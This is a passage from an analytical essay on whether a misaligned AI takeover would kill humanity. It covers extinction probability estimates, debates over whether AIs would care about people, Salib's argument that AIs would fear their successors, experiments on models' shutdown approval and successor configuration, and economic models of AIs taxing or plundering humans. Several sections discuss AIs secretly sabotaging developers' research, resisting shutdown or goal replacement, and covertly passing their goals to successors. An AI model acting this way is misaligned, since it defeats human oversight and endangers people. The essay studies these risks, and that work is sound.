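On Greenblatt's and Christiano's figures, though, this AI would probably kill everyone. If a typical galaxy has 100 billion stars, a trillionth of 4 billion galaxies is 400 million stars, which the AI values at 400 billion points. It would gain far more points by killing people than by sparing them, even if sparing them took only a trillionth of its resources.

Christiano's definition avoids the problem because it measures kindness as a share of resources. That suits a mind whose preferences each have their own budget, like members of a coalition, but an AI that adds everything into one score may not divide its resources that way. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay similarly distinguishes between caring a little and caring enough. An AI that would pay only one dollar for your survival would let you die if the oxygen and shelter you need cost more than that.

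### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt assigns probabilities to all this in notes he describes as low-effort and very speculative. The probabilities are judgements, but readers can use them to see which assumptions matter most.

All of his figures are conditional on a takeover, which he defines as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all the power of civilisations originating on Earth. The AIs must be acting egregiously against their developers' intentions, and no other group of humans can be controlling them. He excludes cases in which the AIs gain power through deals with people and largely keep those deals.

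His broad definition of death includes altering someone without informed consent in a way that they would consider as bad as dying or that turns them into an extremely different person. Uploading counts as death if the person would object to it on reflection. Extinction means that the takeover causes every human to die in this sense within 300 years. People who freely choose to stop existing, or to become something very unlike humans, don't count towards extinction.

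Greenblatt starts with industrial expansion. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive isn't enough. The chance that a motive exists and suffices is therefore

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

which he rounds to 70%. He also allows a 30% chance of a much larger motive, more than one part in a thousand, which would usually overcome the obstacles. This lowers the chance of failure from 20% to about 15%, and the calculation becomes 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%. After a further small allowance for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he settles on a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity. That figure includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Counting smaller disasters too, he expects expansion to kill about 30% of people on average.

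Greenblatt then considers AIs that want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing. This could happen because humans are so prominent in the training data that an AI ends up with strange preferences about them. He gives this an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction. A small benevolent motive would be unlikely to prevent either.

A little concern for humans would also not prevent many deaths during the takeover. Weak AIs might have to kill many people to win or to stay in power, and failed attempts by other AIs could kill many more. But an AI might need human allies for a while and have reason to keep casualties low. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

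The three chances of extinction, 15%, 4% and 5%, add up to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects all causes combined to kill about 35% of people, which adds roughly 25 percentage points. His expected death toll is therefore about half of humanity.

The commenter with the example of the stars follows the same reasoning but puts the chance of AIs caring even a little at no more than 10–15%. He assigns only about 1% to a preference acquired in training. He thinks that if alignment went well enough for an AI's concern for people to survive superintelligence, there would probably be no takeover. If an AI did acquire some concern for humans, he would expect it to satisfy that concern with crude simulated people who praise it around the clock. Most of his 10–15% comes from possible trades with aliens. Greenblatt's 85% also combines the AI's own preferences with payment from aliens or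 simulators, and he doesn't say how much each contributes.

The table shows how much this disagreement matters. It uses Greenblatt's assumption that expansion kills everyone if the AIs have no motive to prevent it. The other inputs are fixed at his values: a 4% chance of extinction from active motives, a 5% chance from the takeover, and 35% of people dying in cases without extinction.

| Chance that AIs have at least a small motive | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people who die |
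| --- | --- | --- |
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 22% | 50% |
| 50% | 54% | 70% |
| 15% (commenter, upper figure) | 86% | 91% |
| 10% (commenter, lower figure) | 91% | 94% |

The first row reproduces Greenblatt's result, apart from his rounding. With the commenter's figures, extinction becomes about four times as likely, and the small probabilities in the rest of the estimate barely change the result. The estimate depends almost entirely on the first number, which has the least evidence behind it.

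### Caring in the right way

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI could have many humanlike preferences without keeping people alive and free. If an AI behaves well 95% of the time, it doesn't follow that the AI is 95% good or that its good part will get a matching share of the universe. The AI may behave well for reasons that no longer apply once it has far more options.

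They doubt that an AI will acquire a preference for every idea it comes across. That tendency looks to them like a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and a tribal past. Even if an AI did acquire a preference for "free people getting what they want", as one among billions, and spent a billionth of the universe on it, the result would depend on how it interpreted the phrase. An AI that granted every wish might destroy humanity the first time somebody wished for that. Another might hold people to the values of the 2020s for ever, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous ones. If an AI put uploaded minds in a simulated world and left them alone, the first to master that world could become a permanent dictator.

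An AI's other preferences could also distort a weak preference for preserving humans. People who want to preserve nature might still remove parasites that eat animals alive, or at least give the victims an anaesthetic. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too. Soares made a related point to Christiano, saying that he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. Even if satisfying humans took very few resources, an AI may see something slightly different and better to do with them.

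Christiano thinks this misdescribes ordinary kindness. If you try to help some creatures and they hate what you are doing, you try something else. He asks Soares to imagine a weaker species that can communicate, has preferences about as coherent as ours, and is waiting for humans to arrive. One member hopes the humans will leave them a trillionth of the universe, while another is sure the humans will transform their society in a way as bad as murder. Christiano finds the second prediction implausible. Helpers who respect autonomy and listen to objections can avoid killing those they help without working out what they would want if they were perfectly wise.

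Soares replied that the creatures might accept every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, like teenagers able to commit themselves permanently to a foolish philosophy. But the exchange led him to take somewhat more seriously the possibility that a misaligned AI would preserve existing people but warp them in some direction it preferred.

The narrow-target argument gives much stronger reason to doubt a good future than to doubt survival. In many of its examples, such as the world stuck with the values of the 2020s, humans are still alive. An AI's preference for keeping people alive can be wrong in many ways, and the AI can still keep them alive. Greenblatt defines death broadly enough to include some of the worst distortions, such as rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the AI, but the definition doesn't include a comfortable life without power.

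Some of the results could be worse than death. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asks why an AI that inherits a trace of human kindness shouldn't also inherit a trace of the human enjoyment of an enemy's suffering. The question is serious because if human data can transmit one weak motive, it can presumably transmit others. Christiano had expressly set spite aside to discuss whether an AI would care at all.

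### Would it last?

The most important part of Yudkowsky and Soares's reply for recursive self-improvement is in a footnote. They write that even if an early AI had something like the right concern, they would mostly not expect that concern to survive once the AI began to reflect on and modify itself.

Habryka explains how reflection might remove an AI's small concern for humans. "Existing", "weak", "agent" and "preference" are human concepts, and a superintelligence might replace them with better ones. Someone in an earlier age might have found it harsh that future people would do nothing for the gods, but modern atheists don't feel less kind for it, because they don't think the gods exist. An AI's concern could likewise shift from living people to an idealised kind of human, or to minds that don't exist yet. Habryka expects that even humans would reach different conclusions from one another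 if they reflected for long enough.

Greenblatt answers that this seems to imply that humans, on reflection, would choose to end human life and use the resources for something else. He finds that implausible and thinks most humans or aliens would want to preserve existing people who wished to go on living. Agents may also make commitments before they finish reflecting, so motives that don't survive reflection could still affect what happens.

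This is a good answer about humans, but it is less convincing about AIs that started with only slight concern for people. Greenblatt himself uses an argument like Habryka's when he estimates the risk from hostile motives. He considers them unlikely partly because an AI, on reflection, would probably endorse something less specific than a preference about the people now alive. Reflection may remove a kind preference about those people for the same reason.

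An AI could lose the preference through reflection, but the preference could also disappear by accident when the AI builds its successor. If the successor had lost its main goal, it would soon behave very differently, and its maker might notice. But if it had lost only a preference that would use a billionth of its resources, it could behave identically for years, until it had to decide what to do with the Earth. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* therefore makes lasting survival depend on AIs that are competent and coordinated enough to prevent unintended changes of values in all their descendants. This makes the experiments on whether an AI's traits persist in its successors important for the argument.

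### Inheritance rather than convergence

Any patient AI that expects to control a large part of the universe would give up relatively little by sparing people, whether its goal is to prove theorems or make paperclips. This is close to a convergent fact, but it gives an AI no reason to spare them. The motive that Christiano and Greenblatt add, a little concern for humans, comes mainly from how people make AIs. An AI trained only on chess would have much less opportunity to acquire it.

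Christiano's idea that any messy collection of preferences is likely to include some kindness would apply more widely, and could cover alien minds and AIs that had never seen human writing. But the evidence for it comes from a single species, and Soares and Yudkowsky can reasonably ask how much that shows about very different minds.

The argument does partly meet the requirement that nobody should have to make the AI care about people, since training could produce the concern by accident. Companies all train on much the same human writing, so AIs with otherwise different goals might acquire it. Human survival would then be a common outcome among the AIs that people are likely to build, but not among all possible AIs. Because the concern would have the same origin in each AI, their failures would also be correlated. If training for research removes a slight concern for people from one company's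 AIs, similar training will probably remove it from the others.

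## The case that a self-improving AI would fear its own successors

The usual argument for extinction combines the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence with the premise that aligning a powerful AI is hard. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, accepts all three and points out that they apply whether or not the AI's maker is human. An AI about to build a more capable AI is in the same position as its own developers were. If the new system has different goals, it may destroy its maker or take its maker's resources. An AI that wants to achieve its goals would therefore have a strong reason not to improve itself, and Good's intelligence explosion might stall as soon as it became possible.

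Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, uses "fear" as a metaphor. His argument requires only that an AI act in ways that protect its goals, whether or not it feels anything.

### Why a successor could endanger its maker

In Salib's simplest case, a paperclip-making AI builds a more powerful AI and tells it to collect the world's steel. The steel AI starts dismantling the computers the paperclip AI runs on. The paperclip AI tries to disable the steel AI, which then destroys it.

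An AI could give its successor the same goal, but the two might still compete. Humans find it hard to write down what they want, whereas an AI can exactly copy its *objective function*, the rule its developers wrote to score its behaviour during training. If that rule rewards the AI only for paperclips it makes itself, the copy will reward the successor only for the successor's own paperclips. The two AIs will then compete for metal, and the successor will be better at getting it. Salib expects self-centred goals to be common, because training has to reward a system for what it does. A system that scored a point whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip would learn very little.

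The AI could instead share one objective with its successor, so that a paperclip made by either raises the same score. Or it could retrain itself, so that there is no second system to compete with. Salib thinks these methods fail too because of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns to pursue something that went along with reward in training rather than what the objective function describes. Natural selection favoured humans who reproduced, but it left them wanting food and sex, and learning about evolution didn't make them put reproduction first. In an experiment Salib cites, researchers trained an AI to open chests in an environment that always had more chests than keys. When they then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless.

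Suppose the paperclip AI earned its rewards by bending wire, and came to value bending for its own sake. Its successor trains on the same objective, discovers that casting is faster, and comes to value casting instead. The successor is an improvement according to the objective function, but a disaster for its maker, because it will use up the world's metal without bending any of it. The maker can't simply copy its real goal into the successor, because that goal is spread across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read, and human developers face the same problem.

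Salib expects misgeneralisation to be the usual result of training. Many goals correlate with reward, so a system will probably earn its first rewards by pursuing one of the wrong ones, and later training will build on that goal. Concrete goals are also easier to plan with. People, for example, don't decide what to do in the morning by estimating the effect on their number of descendants.

### Which ability comes first

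Whether an AI would hold back depends on which of three abilities it has: to improve itself, to see the risk in doing so, and to align a successor with its own goals. An AI that can improve itself will pause if it sees the risk and can't yet align a successor. Otherwise it will go ahead. Salib works through the six orders in which an AI could gain these abilities and gives each an initial danger rating.

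| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger to humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves itself, then pauses until it can align | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves itself without pausing | High |
| See risk, improve, align | Pauses until it can align | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
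| Align, improve, see risk | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Only the two orders that end with alignment involve any restraint. Salib describes the fourth order as a pause too, but there the AI is waiting only because it doesn't yet know how to improve itself. Once it learns how, it behaves exactly like the AI in the fifth, so it is hard to see why one is rated low and the other high.

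Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because easier abilities should come first. To see the risk, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it must also be very good at machine-learning research. Alignment looks harder still, because many more designs would produce a capable AI than one that is both capable and aligned. Humans fit this pattern. Most people can follow the plot of *Terminator 2*, a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that AI progress will plateau at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

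He adds that some of the dangerous orders would be good news if they were likely. If aligning an AI were easier than improving one, humans would probably solve alignment soon, since they can already improve AI. But this assumes that alignment is about as hard for humans as it is for AIs. If an AI can align a successor with itself more easily than humans can align an AI with themselves, it could start improving itself while humans were still far from solving alignment.

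The claim that an AI must see the risk before it can improve itself is also open to doubt. Conitzer observes that researchers can stumble on a good idea just by trying many things. An AI could do the same without thinking about its own goals. Salib accepts that people might use narrow systems of this kind to improve AI, and he calls this a serious danger, but he doesn't count it as self-improvement. That distinction hardly affects whether humans would survive the result.

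### Gans's powerless paperclip-maker

The economist Joshua Gans had reached a similar conclusion with a formal model. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, imagines an economy that runs on force, in which a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one owns. Humans range in strength from *s* = 0 to *s* = 1, and those of strength *s* own resources *f*(*s*). An AI that wants paperclips can spend *c*(*y*) to reach strength *y* and then take the resources of everyone weaker. It chooses *y* to leave as much as possible for paperclips:

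∫₀ʸ *f*(*s*) d*s* − *c*(*y*)

If robbing the next-strongest person always yields more resources than gaining the extra strength uses up, the AI continues to *y* = 1 and takes everything. For example, suppose everyone owns the same amount, total resources equal 1, and *c*(*y*) = 0.4*y*². The AI is left with *y* − 0.4*y*², which is largest at *y* = 1. It uses 40% of the world's resources to become powerful, turns the other 60% into paperclips, and leaves humans with nothing.

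Gans then assumes instead that an AI can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in power. The paperclip AI starts with no strength, so a power-seeking AI would soon be able to take its resources along with everyone else's. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips, so it never switches the power-seeker on. It does switch on research AIs, because they lack the power to take its resources. The same reasoning stops the research AIs from switching on a power-seeker.

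AIs without power can acquire resources only through voluntary trade, so Gans concludes that a paperclip AI can't make humans worse off. That conclusion is too strong even if the AIs stay powerless, because a highly productive AI could outbid people for land or electricity.

Salib considers two of the model's assumptions highly debatable: that an AI can gain power only through a separate specialist, and that it can't align that specialist. Gans, who published a journal version in *AI & Society* in 2026, discusses both. The paperclip AI might create a specialist whose goal was to collect resources and hand them over. Gans replies that the specialist could never be certain it had finished, so it would keep gathering power in case it needed more, using resources the AI wanted for paperclips. He accepts that the restraint disappears if a single AI can learn to gain power while keeping its original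 goal, but his paper doesn't settle whether it can.

The model also gives no reassurance about an AI whose original goal is power. In VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem*, Gans writes that the greater risk is that a human will deliberately build such an AI and that it will succeed. Salib's argument doesn't need the assumption about specialists, because it also covers an AI that modifies itself, but it still assumes that alignment is hard for the AI.

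### Could an AI trust its successor after all?

An AI might find alignment easier than its developers do, because it could experiment on copies of itself and delete those that went wrong. Its goals might also be simpler, since wanting more steel is simpler than wanting humanity to flourish. If simple goals are easier to pass on, fear of successors would restrain AIs that care about people in complicated ways, but not AIs that just want steel.

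Salib answers that a goal acquired in training is hard to read even when the objective function is simple. This is a good answer for AIs built with current methods, but an AI may not have to read its goal to pass it on. It could start the successor from its own parameters, train it in small stages, and check at each stage whether the successor still made the same choices it would. A successor with other goals might hide them, so this wouldn't guarantee that the goal had been passed on, but the AI may not need a guarantee.

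A guarantee would be hard to obtain because an agent can't predict everything a smarter successor will do. It has to trust the successor on more general grounds. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reviews formal work on this problem from 2013 onwards. Researchers have shown that idealised agents preserve their goals under certain conditions. It is not yet known how systems based on language models could meet similar requirements over long series of updates.

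An AI could also choose improvements that seem unlikely to affect its goals, such as more memory, faster chips or a better search tool, just as someone who would refuse experimental brain surgery might still use a calculator. For extra labour, the AI could run copies of itself and delete each one when its task was finished. Salib replies that copies with self-centred goals would be rivals, and that large groups often behave in ways none of their members wanted. Building better chips could require a factory, which people might notice and stop. Running much faster might itself change an AI's priorities.

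These reasons for caution don't rule out every small improvement, and small improvements add up. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of changing the AI's goal. After a hundred steps, the chance that the goal has survived is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An AI that judges each step separately might take all hundred, although it would have refused a single step with a 63% chance of changing its goal.

How much risk an AI should accept depends on what it has to lose. Let *V* be the value, by its own goals, of staying as it is, and *W* the value of a more capable successor that shares those goals. If *p* is the chance that the successor does share them, and a successor with other goals is worth nothing, the AI should build it when

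*pW* > *V*

An AI that could achieve only a tenth as much alone as through a loyal successor should build a successor if *p* is above 10%. If its developers are about to replace it, *V* may be close to zero, in which case even a very unreliable successor is worth building. Salib notes that developers tend to stop running obsolete models, and sees this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research. It is equally a reason for an AI to build its own successor before the developers build theirs. Restraint makes most sense for an AI with a secure future, which most commercial models don't have.

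### One reckless AI in a hundred

If ninety-nine AIs see the danger and refuse to build a more capable AI, their caution makes no difference unless they can also stop the hundredth from building it. The hundredth could be an ordinary AI agent that is told to speed up a training program and does so without considering whether the resulting model will share its goals.

If each of a hundred AIs had an independent 1% chance of being reckless, the chance of at least one reckless AI would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chances wouldn't be independent, since many AIs would be copies of the same model. This could make a reckless AI less likely in any one generation, but companies keep releasing new models, and each release is another chance of one.

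Salib answers that AIs could coordinate better than humans do. They might show one another their code, and an AI could predict the behaviour of an exact copy of itself. Only a handful of AIs may be able to improve themselves at first, and small groups reach agreement more easily.

He also suggests that the situation may be less hostile than a typical arms race. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by building the dangerous system whatever the other side does. In a *stag hunt*, each side prefers that nobody builds it and goes ahead only if it expects the other to, so a believable promise not to build it can be enough to stop both. Conitzer reports that participants at the FAR.AI event disagreed about whether the human decision to start recursive self-improvement is a prisoner's dilemma.

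Exchanging code would make promises believable only if the AIs could understand the code. Salib acknowledges in a footnote that this may be a hard interpretability problem, but it is more serious for his argument than the footnote suggests. AIs that could read one another's goals from billions of parameters could enforce a pause, but they could probably also inspect a successor's goals in the same way. They would then have much less reason to fear the successor, and so much less need for a pause.

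The AIs would have to stop humans as well, since companies would keep building more capable models. Salib thinks the AIs might corrupt researchers' data, put bugs in their code, damage their hardware, or produce false results that lead to dead ends. A lasting pause might therefore require AIs to secretly sabotage their developers.

### How current models treat their successors

Experiments give little sign that current models fear being replaced, though the evidence is thin. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) asked five open-weight models to configure their own successors. In one scenario, the model has developed a more capable successor at its operator's request and will retire once the successor is running. It can train the successor to see itself as the model's continuation, as a separate individual that obeys the model before the operator, or as a separate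 individual that obeys the operator. Hao and Ho asked each model 192 times, varying the order of the options. The models chose a successor that obeys the operator in 96% of their answers.

Hao and Ho then trained versions of each model to give the word "I" a particular meaning. They trained each version on 1,200 short dialogues. In one version, the dialogues stated that the model *is* its weights and ends when no copy of them exists. Other versions learned to identify with their running process, their family of models, their goal or their preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes, intentions or value judgements. The table shows the average results, in percent.

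| What "I" refers to | Successor continues the model | Successor obeys the model | Successor obeys the operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No added training | 4 | 0 | 96 |
| Weights | 11 | 4 | 85 |
| Running process | 10 | 4 | 86 |
| Model family | 48 | 8 | 43 |
| Goal | 44 | 10 | 46 |
| Preferences | 43 | 17 | 41 |

A new model can't have its predecessor's exact weights or continue its running process, but it can belong to the same family or have the same goal. Versions that identified with something the successor could share chose the successor as their continuation almost half the time. Hao and Ho describe this as going against the operator's instruction, but the scenario contains no instruction about which option to choose and leaves the decision to the model.

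In another scenario, closer to Salib's concern, the model must decide whether to approve its own shutdown, including the deletion of its parameters, so that another system can take over its work. Models without the added training approved in 58% of answers even when the replacement was an unrelated system with a different objective and different preferences. Versions that identified with their preferences approved an unrelated replacement in only 13% of answers, but an identical one in 84%. Salib would predict roughly this pattern for an AI that cares about its goals, because it would give way to a system that shares them and resist one that doesn't.

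When the models without added training could give a successor either their current preferences or different ones, they also kept the current ones in about 98% of answers. This may reflect a general tendency to leave settings alone, because the gpt-oss, Muse, Qwen and DeepSeek models also kept existing preferences in 88–100% of answers when they configured the successor of an unrelated system.

None of the successor scenarios lets the model decline to build a successor, so the experiment can't show whether a model would choose to pause. The models also answered hypothetical questions, with no tools and no way to act on their choices. Hao and Ho trained each version only once. Still, the results suggest that an AI with a strong idea of what it is may try to shape its successor rather than refuse to make one. Hao and Ho also cite a 2026 experiment by Raymond Douglas and colleagues, in which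 a persona created by fine-tuning directed its own replication into fresh weights.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how writing about AI affects models trained on it, includes a test question about the same strategy. In the question, which draws on the scenario *AI 2027*, a model can influence its successor's training. The misaligned answer is to give the successor the model's own goals while making it appear to follow the official specification. An AI that expected this to work would have no reason to pause.

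Conitzer ran a more direct, informal test. He asked an AI to train as large a language model as it could from scratch, and it did so from a single general prompt. When he asked it to improve the result, it readily tested various changes, apparently with some success. The new model was far weaker than the AI that made it, so that AI had no reason to fear it. Claude's successors at Anthropic are more capable than it is, but its large share of the research there suggests that it doesn't generally refuse to work on them. AIs don't yet seem to be asking for a plateau, though this doesn't refute Salib's prediction of one, which depends on AIs getting what they want.

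### From a pause to survival

Salib thinks a pause by AIs would give humans time. AIs at roughly human level would find alignment about as hard as people do, so people would have a real chance of solving it first. People could then align the existing AIs, which would make only improvements that were good for humans. But Salib doesn't explain why a misaligned AI would leave people alive during the pause, and its fear of successors gives it a reason to kill them.

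A cautious AI would have the motive that Soares described, since people are most likely to build the next AI. Sabotaging their research might work for a while, but they could discover the sabotage and start again. Killing them would let the AI pause without ever having to worry about what they might build.

An AI that had stopped at human level might find this too difficult or too dangerous, especially if it still needed people to run power stations and make chips. It might prefer to seize control of computing and forbid the training of powerful models. Humans would then be disempowered, though daily life could continue much as before. People would survive because the AI was weak and needed them. Its caution about successors would help only by keeping it weak for longer, and it could stop needing people without becoming any more intelligent, once there were more robots. Salib himself warns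 that AIs well short of superintelligence could do as much harm as a nuclear war or a pandemic.

The pause would also end once the AI solved alignment for itself, because it could then give successors its own goals. Those goals might include nothing about people. The AI could improve itself as far as possible, and the default argument for extinction would apply again, so the pause would have protected people only through the transition. It would protect them indefinitely only if alignment remained too hard for every AI at the level where it stopped improving itself.

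AIs might find a reliable way to give an AI chosen goals before humans do. Developers can run many copies of a human-level AI at once, and Salib warns that millions of copies working together could amount to a superintelligence. Even if humans found the method first, a misaligned AI could use it too, so people would have to use it on the existing AIs before those AIs used it on their successors. The existing AIs would have reason to resist, because the method would replace their goals.

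## The case that humans are worth more alive

An AI that doesn't care about people still has a reason to spare them if they produce more for it than it could get from their land, energy and atoms. Butler's machines had this reason because only humans could repair them. Thompson (2026), an economist at the University of Mississippi, argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that a superintelligence could have the same reason. He compares the AI to a ruler whose subjects can't resist. He accepts much of the default argument. His AI gives no weight to human welfare, wants more resources and, except in his opening case, is too strong for anyone to punish.

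### Four games about zinc

The AI in Thompson's model makes paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. In the simplest game, people are still strong enough to take stolen zinc back and punish the AI, perhaps with a fine or a limit on its electricity. The payoffs are:

| What happens | AI's payoff | Humans' payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI trades | Eₐ | Eₕ |
| AI steals, humans do nothing | Sₐ | −Hₕ |
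| AI steals, humans punish it | −Pₐ | −Cₕ |

The AI does best if it steals and goes unpunished (Sₐ), less well if it trades (Eₐ), and worst if it steals and is punished (−Pₐ). After a theft, people will punish the AI only if doing so hurts them less than the theft itself (Cₕ < Hₕ). The AI can predict this, so it trades if the threat of punishment is believable and steals if it isn't. Thompson adds that people might sensibly tolerate some theft, as societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much.

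He then makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it rivals of equal strength, each dominant in its own territory. People can move some of their zinc production from one territory to another. The local AI can still steal everything, for a payoff of Sₐ, but people will then leave for good, and it will collect only sₐ in every later period. Or it can *skim*, taking little enough that people stay, and collect Tₐ every period. Let δ be the AI's discount factor, the value it puts today on one unit that arrives a period later. Skimming is at least as good as stealing when

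Tₐ/(1 − δ) ≥ Sₐ + δsₐ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ(Sₐ − sₐ) ≥ Sₐ − Tₐ

A very patient AI (δ close to 1) will skim whenever Tₐ is larger than sₐ, because a modest, lasting income is worth more to it than one large theft. This protects people only while they can leave, and an AI strong enough to take everything could probably also stop them from leaving.

In the next version, people have nowhere to go because one AI dominates or several collude. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a passing bandit takes everything, but a bandit who rules the same villages every year does better by taxing the villagers, so that they still have a reason to plant crops. The AI does better by taxing people when the same inequality holds, with Tₐ as the tax revenue and sₐ as what the AI can still collect from people who have lost everything.

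Thompson expects a superintelligence to tax humans rather than plunder them, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan, so most of its existence lies in the future. He therefore warns against a safety proposal to train AIs to care only about the short term, since such an AI would have more reason to plunder if it became powerful anyway. He argues that a patient AI that owned people as slaves would likewise feed them, give them medical care and educate them if that increased their output. This would protect them somewhat from cruelty, but they would still be enslaved.

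In the last game the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future revenue to protect. People move first. If they produce a surplus, the AI steals it. If they produce only what they need themselves, there is hardly anything to steal, and the AI does better by ignoring them, for a payoff of Iₐ, or by paying in advance for zinc that doesn't exist yet. A purchase worth Eₐ on delivery is worth βEₐ now, where β is the AI's discount factor for the wait, so the AI pays if β ≥ Iₐ/Eₐ. If Iₐ is 8 and Eₐ is 10, β must be at least 0.8. Thompson adapted this game from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in late precolonial west central Africa. The threat to produce nothing extra works only if billions of people carry it out together, and the game leaves out the possibility that the AI forces them to work.

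Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. If any one of these conditions is missing, he expects the AI to stop short of taking everything.

### What the land would yield without people

This conclusion depends on a fourth condition, which Thompson builds into his ranking of the payoffs. In both repeated games sₐ is smaller than Tₐ, so the AI always earns less in the years after a plunder than it would have from skimming or taxing. That is plausible if the AI wants only what people make. But people also occupy land and use energy, and the default argument is mostly about those resources. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models an AI that diverts all energy and materials to a good that does nothing to keep people alive.

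An illustration with invented numbers shows how much the difference matters. Suppose people produce 1 unit per period and the AI takes half. With a discount factor of 0.9, sparing them is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. If the AI seizes everything instead, it gets 1 unit now, plus *R* in this and every later period from the resources that people no longer use. That is worth 1 + 10*R*, so sparing people is the better choice only while *R* is below 0.4. For any discount factor, the condition is

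*R* < δ − 0.5

and even unlimited patience raises the limit only to 0.5. The table compares an AI with a discount factor of 0.9 and a more patient one with 0.99.

| *R* | Sparing (δ = 0.9) | Seizing (δ = 0.9) | Sparing (δ = 0.99) | Seizing (δ = 0.99) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 5 | 1.5 | 50 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2 | 50 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3 | 50 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 41 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 9 | 50 | 81 |

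When *R* is 0.8, even a patient AI gains by seizing everything. It gains 31 units, while the less patient one gains only 4, because the patient AI gives more weight to the land's future income. Heavier taxes would help a little. If people need 0.2 units to stay alive and keep working, the AI can collect up to 0.8, and a perfectly patient AI will spare them while *R* is below 0.8. In general, a perfectly patient AI spares people only if their surplus over subsistence is larger than what it could get from the same resources by itself.

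Self-improvement raises *R* because, as Bostrom argued, better technology creates new uses for the same matter. An early AI without robots could do almost nothing with an abandoned farm, while a later one could cover it with solar panels and computers. The AI could also raise human output by giving people better tools. But human bodies will still need food and sleep, while the AI can redesign anything it might replace them with. I see no reason to expect human output to keep up for long.

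If *R* starts at 0.05 and doubles with each generation, the AI with a discount factor of 0.9 is indifferent between waiting and seizing everything after three doublings, and seizes everything after the fourth. Foreseeing this gives it no reason to seize everything earlier. By waiting one period, it collects 0.5 now and can still seize the next period's unit, which is worth 0.9 today, for a total of 1.4. Seizing now would bring it 1 + *R*. So it waits while *R* is below 0.4, and people live through the transition but not much beyond it. How long the transition takes depends largely on how soon machines can do without human labour.

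Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing people have. He says it would have little reason to steal, though it might do great damage as a by-product, and that people might pay it to do less damage. But such an AI would be very hard to pay, because people could pay only with something it wanted.

### Comparative advantage and the price of food

Thompson expects a superintelligence to want human zinc because of *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

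Suppose that in a day an AI can design 1,000 circuits or sort 100 kilograms of zinc, while a person can design one circuit or sort 10 kilograms. Sorting a kilogram of zinc means giving up 10 circuits for the AI but only a tenth of a circuit for the person. Both gain if the person sorts zinc and the AI gives them somewhere between a tenth of a circuit and 10 circuits for each kilogram. *AGI will not make labor worthless* applies the principle to human-level AI. AIs would have to choose between tasks, just as a skilled worker can't work on an assembly line and teach at a university at the same time.

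The example leaves out whether the person can live on the payment. Suppose the land and energy that keep this person alive could run one more AI. Replacing the person would lose the first AI 10 kilograms of zinc a day, but the additional AI could sort 100. The first AI does better by trading with the person than by leaving them alone, but it does best by replacing them. In MIRI's sunlight essay, Yudkowsky points out that the usual arithmetic assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. Owners could send horses to the glue factory because a horse's work doesn't always earn enough to buy its hay.

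According to a comment on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, comparative advantage determines which tasks people should do but not what they earn, and about 20% of people in Africa are undernourished today. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* notes that people may still prefer human athletes, entertainers and companions. These jobs could support a human economy inside an AI's territory, but the AI would gain nothing from taxing that economy unless it wanted what the economy produced.

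Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, works out what could happen to wages. In his model, output depends on technology *A*, labour *L*, capital *K* and land *W*:

*Y* = *A* *L*ᵃ *K*ᵇ *W*ᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. AIs that can do every job count as workers, and they can also build factories, so labour and capital can both multiply while the supply of land stays fixed. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of *n*, the wage changes by a factor of *n*⁻ᶜ, where *c* is land's share of output. If *c* is 0.1, a millionfold increase in both cuts wages to about a quarter unless technology becomes four times as productive.

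Barnett thinks technology may well improve that much at first, so wages could rise for many years. But he doesn't think it can improve forever. Growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, the scarcity of land and energy pushes wages down.

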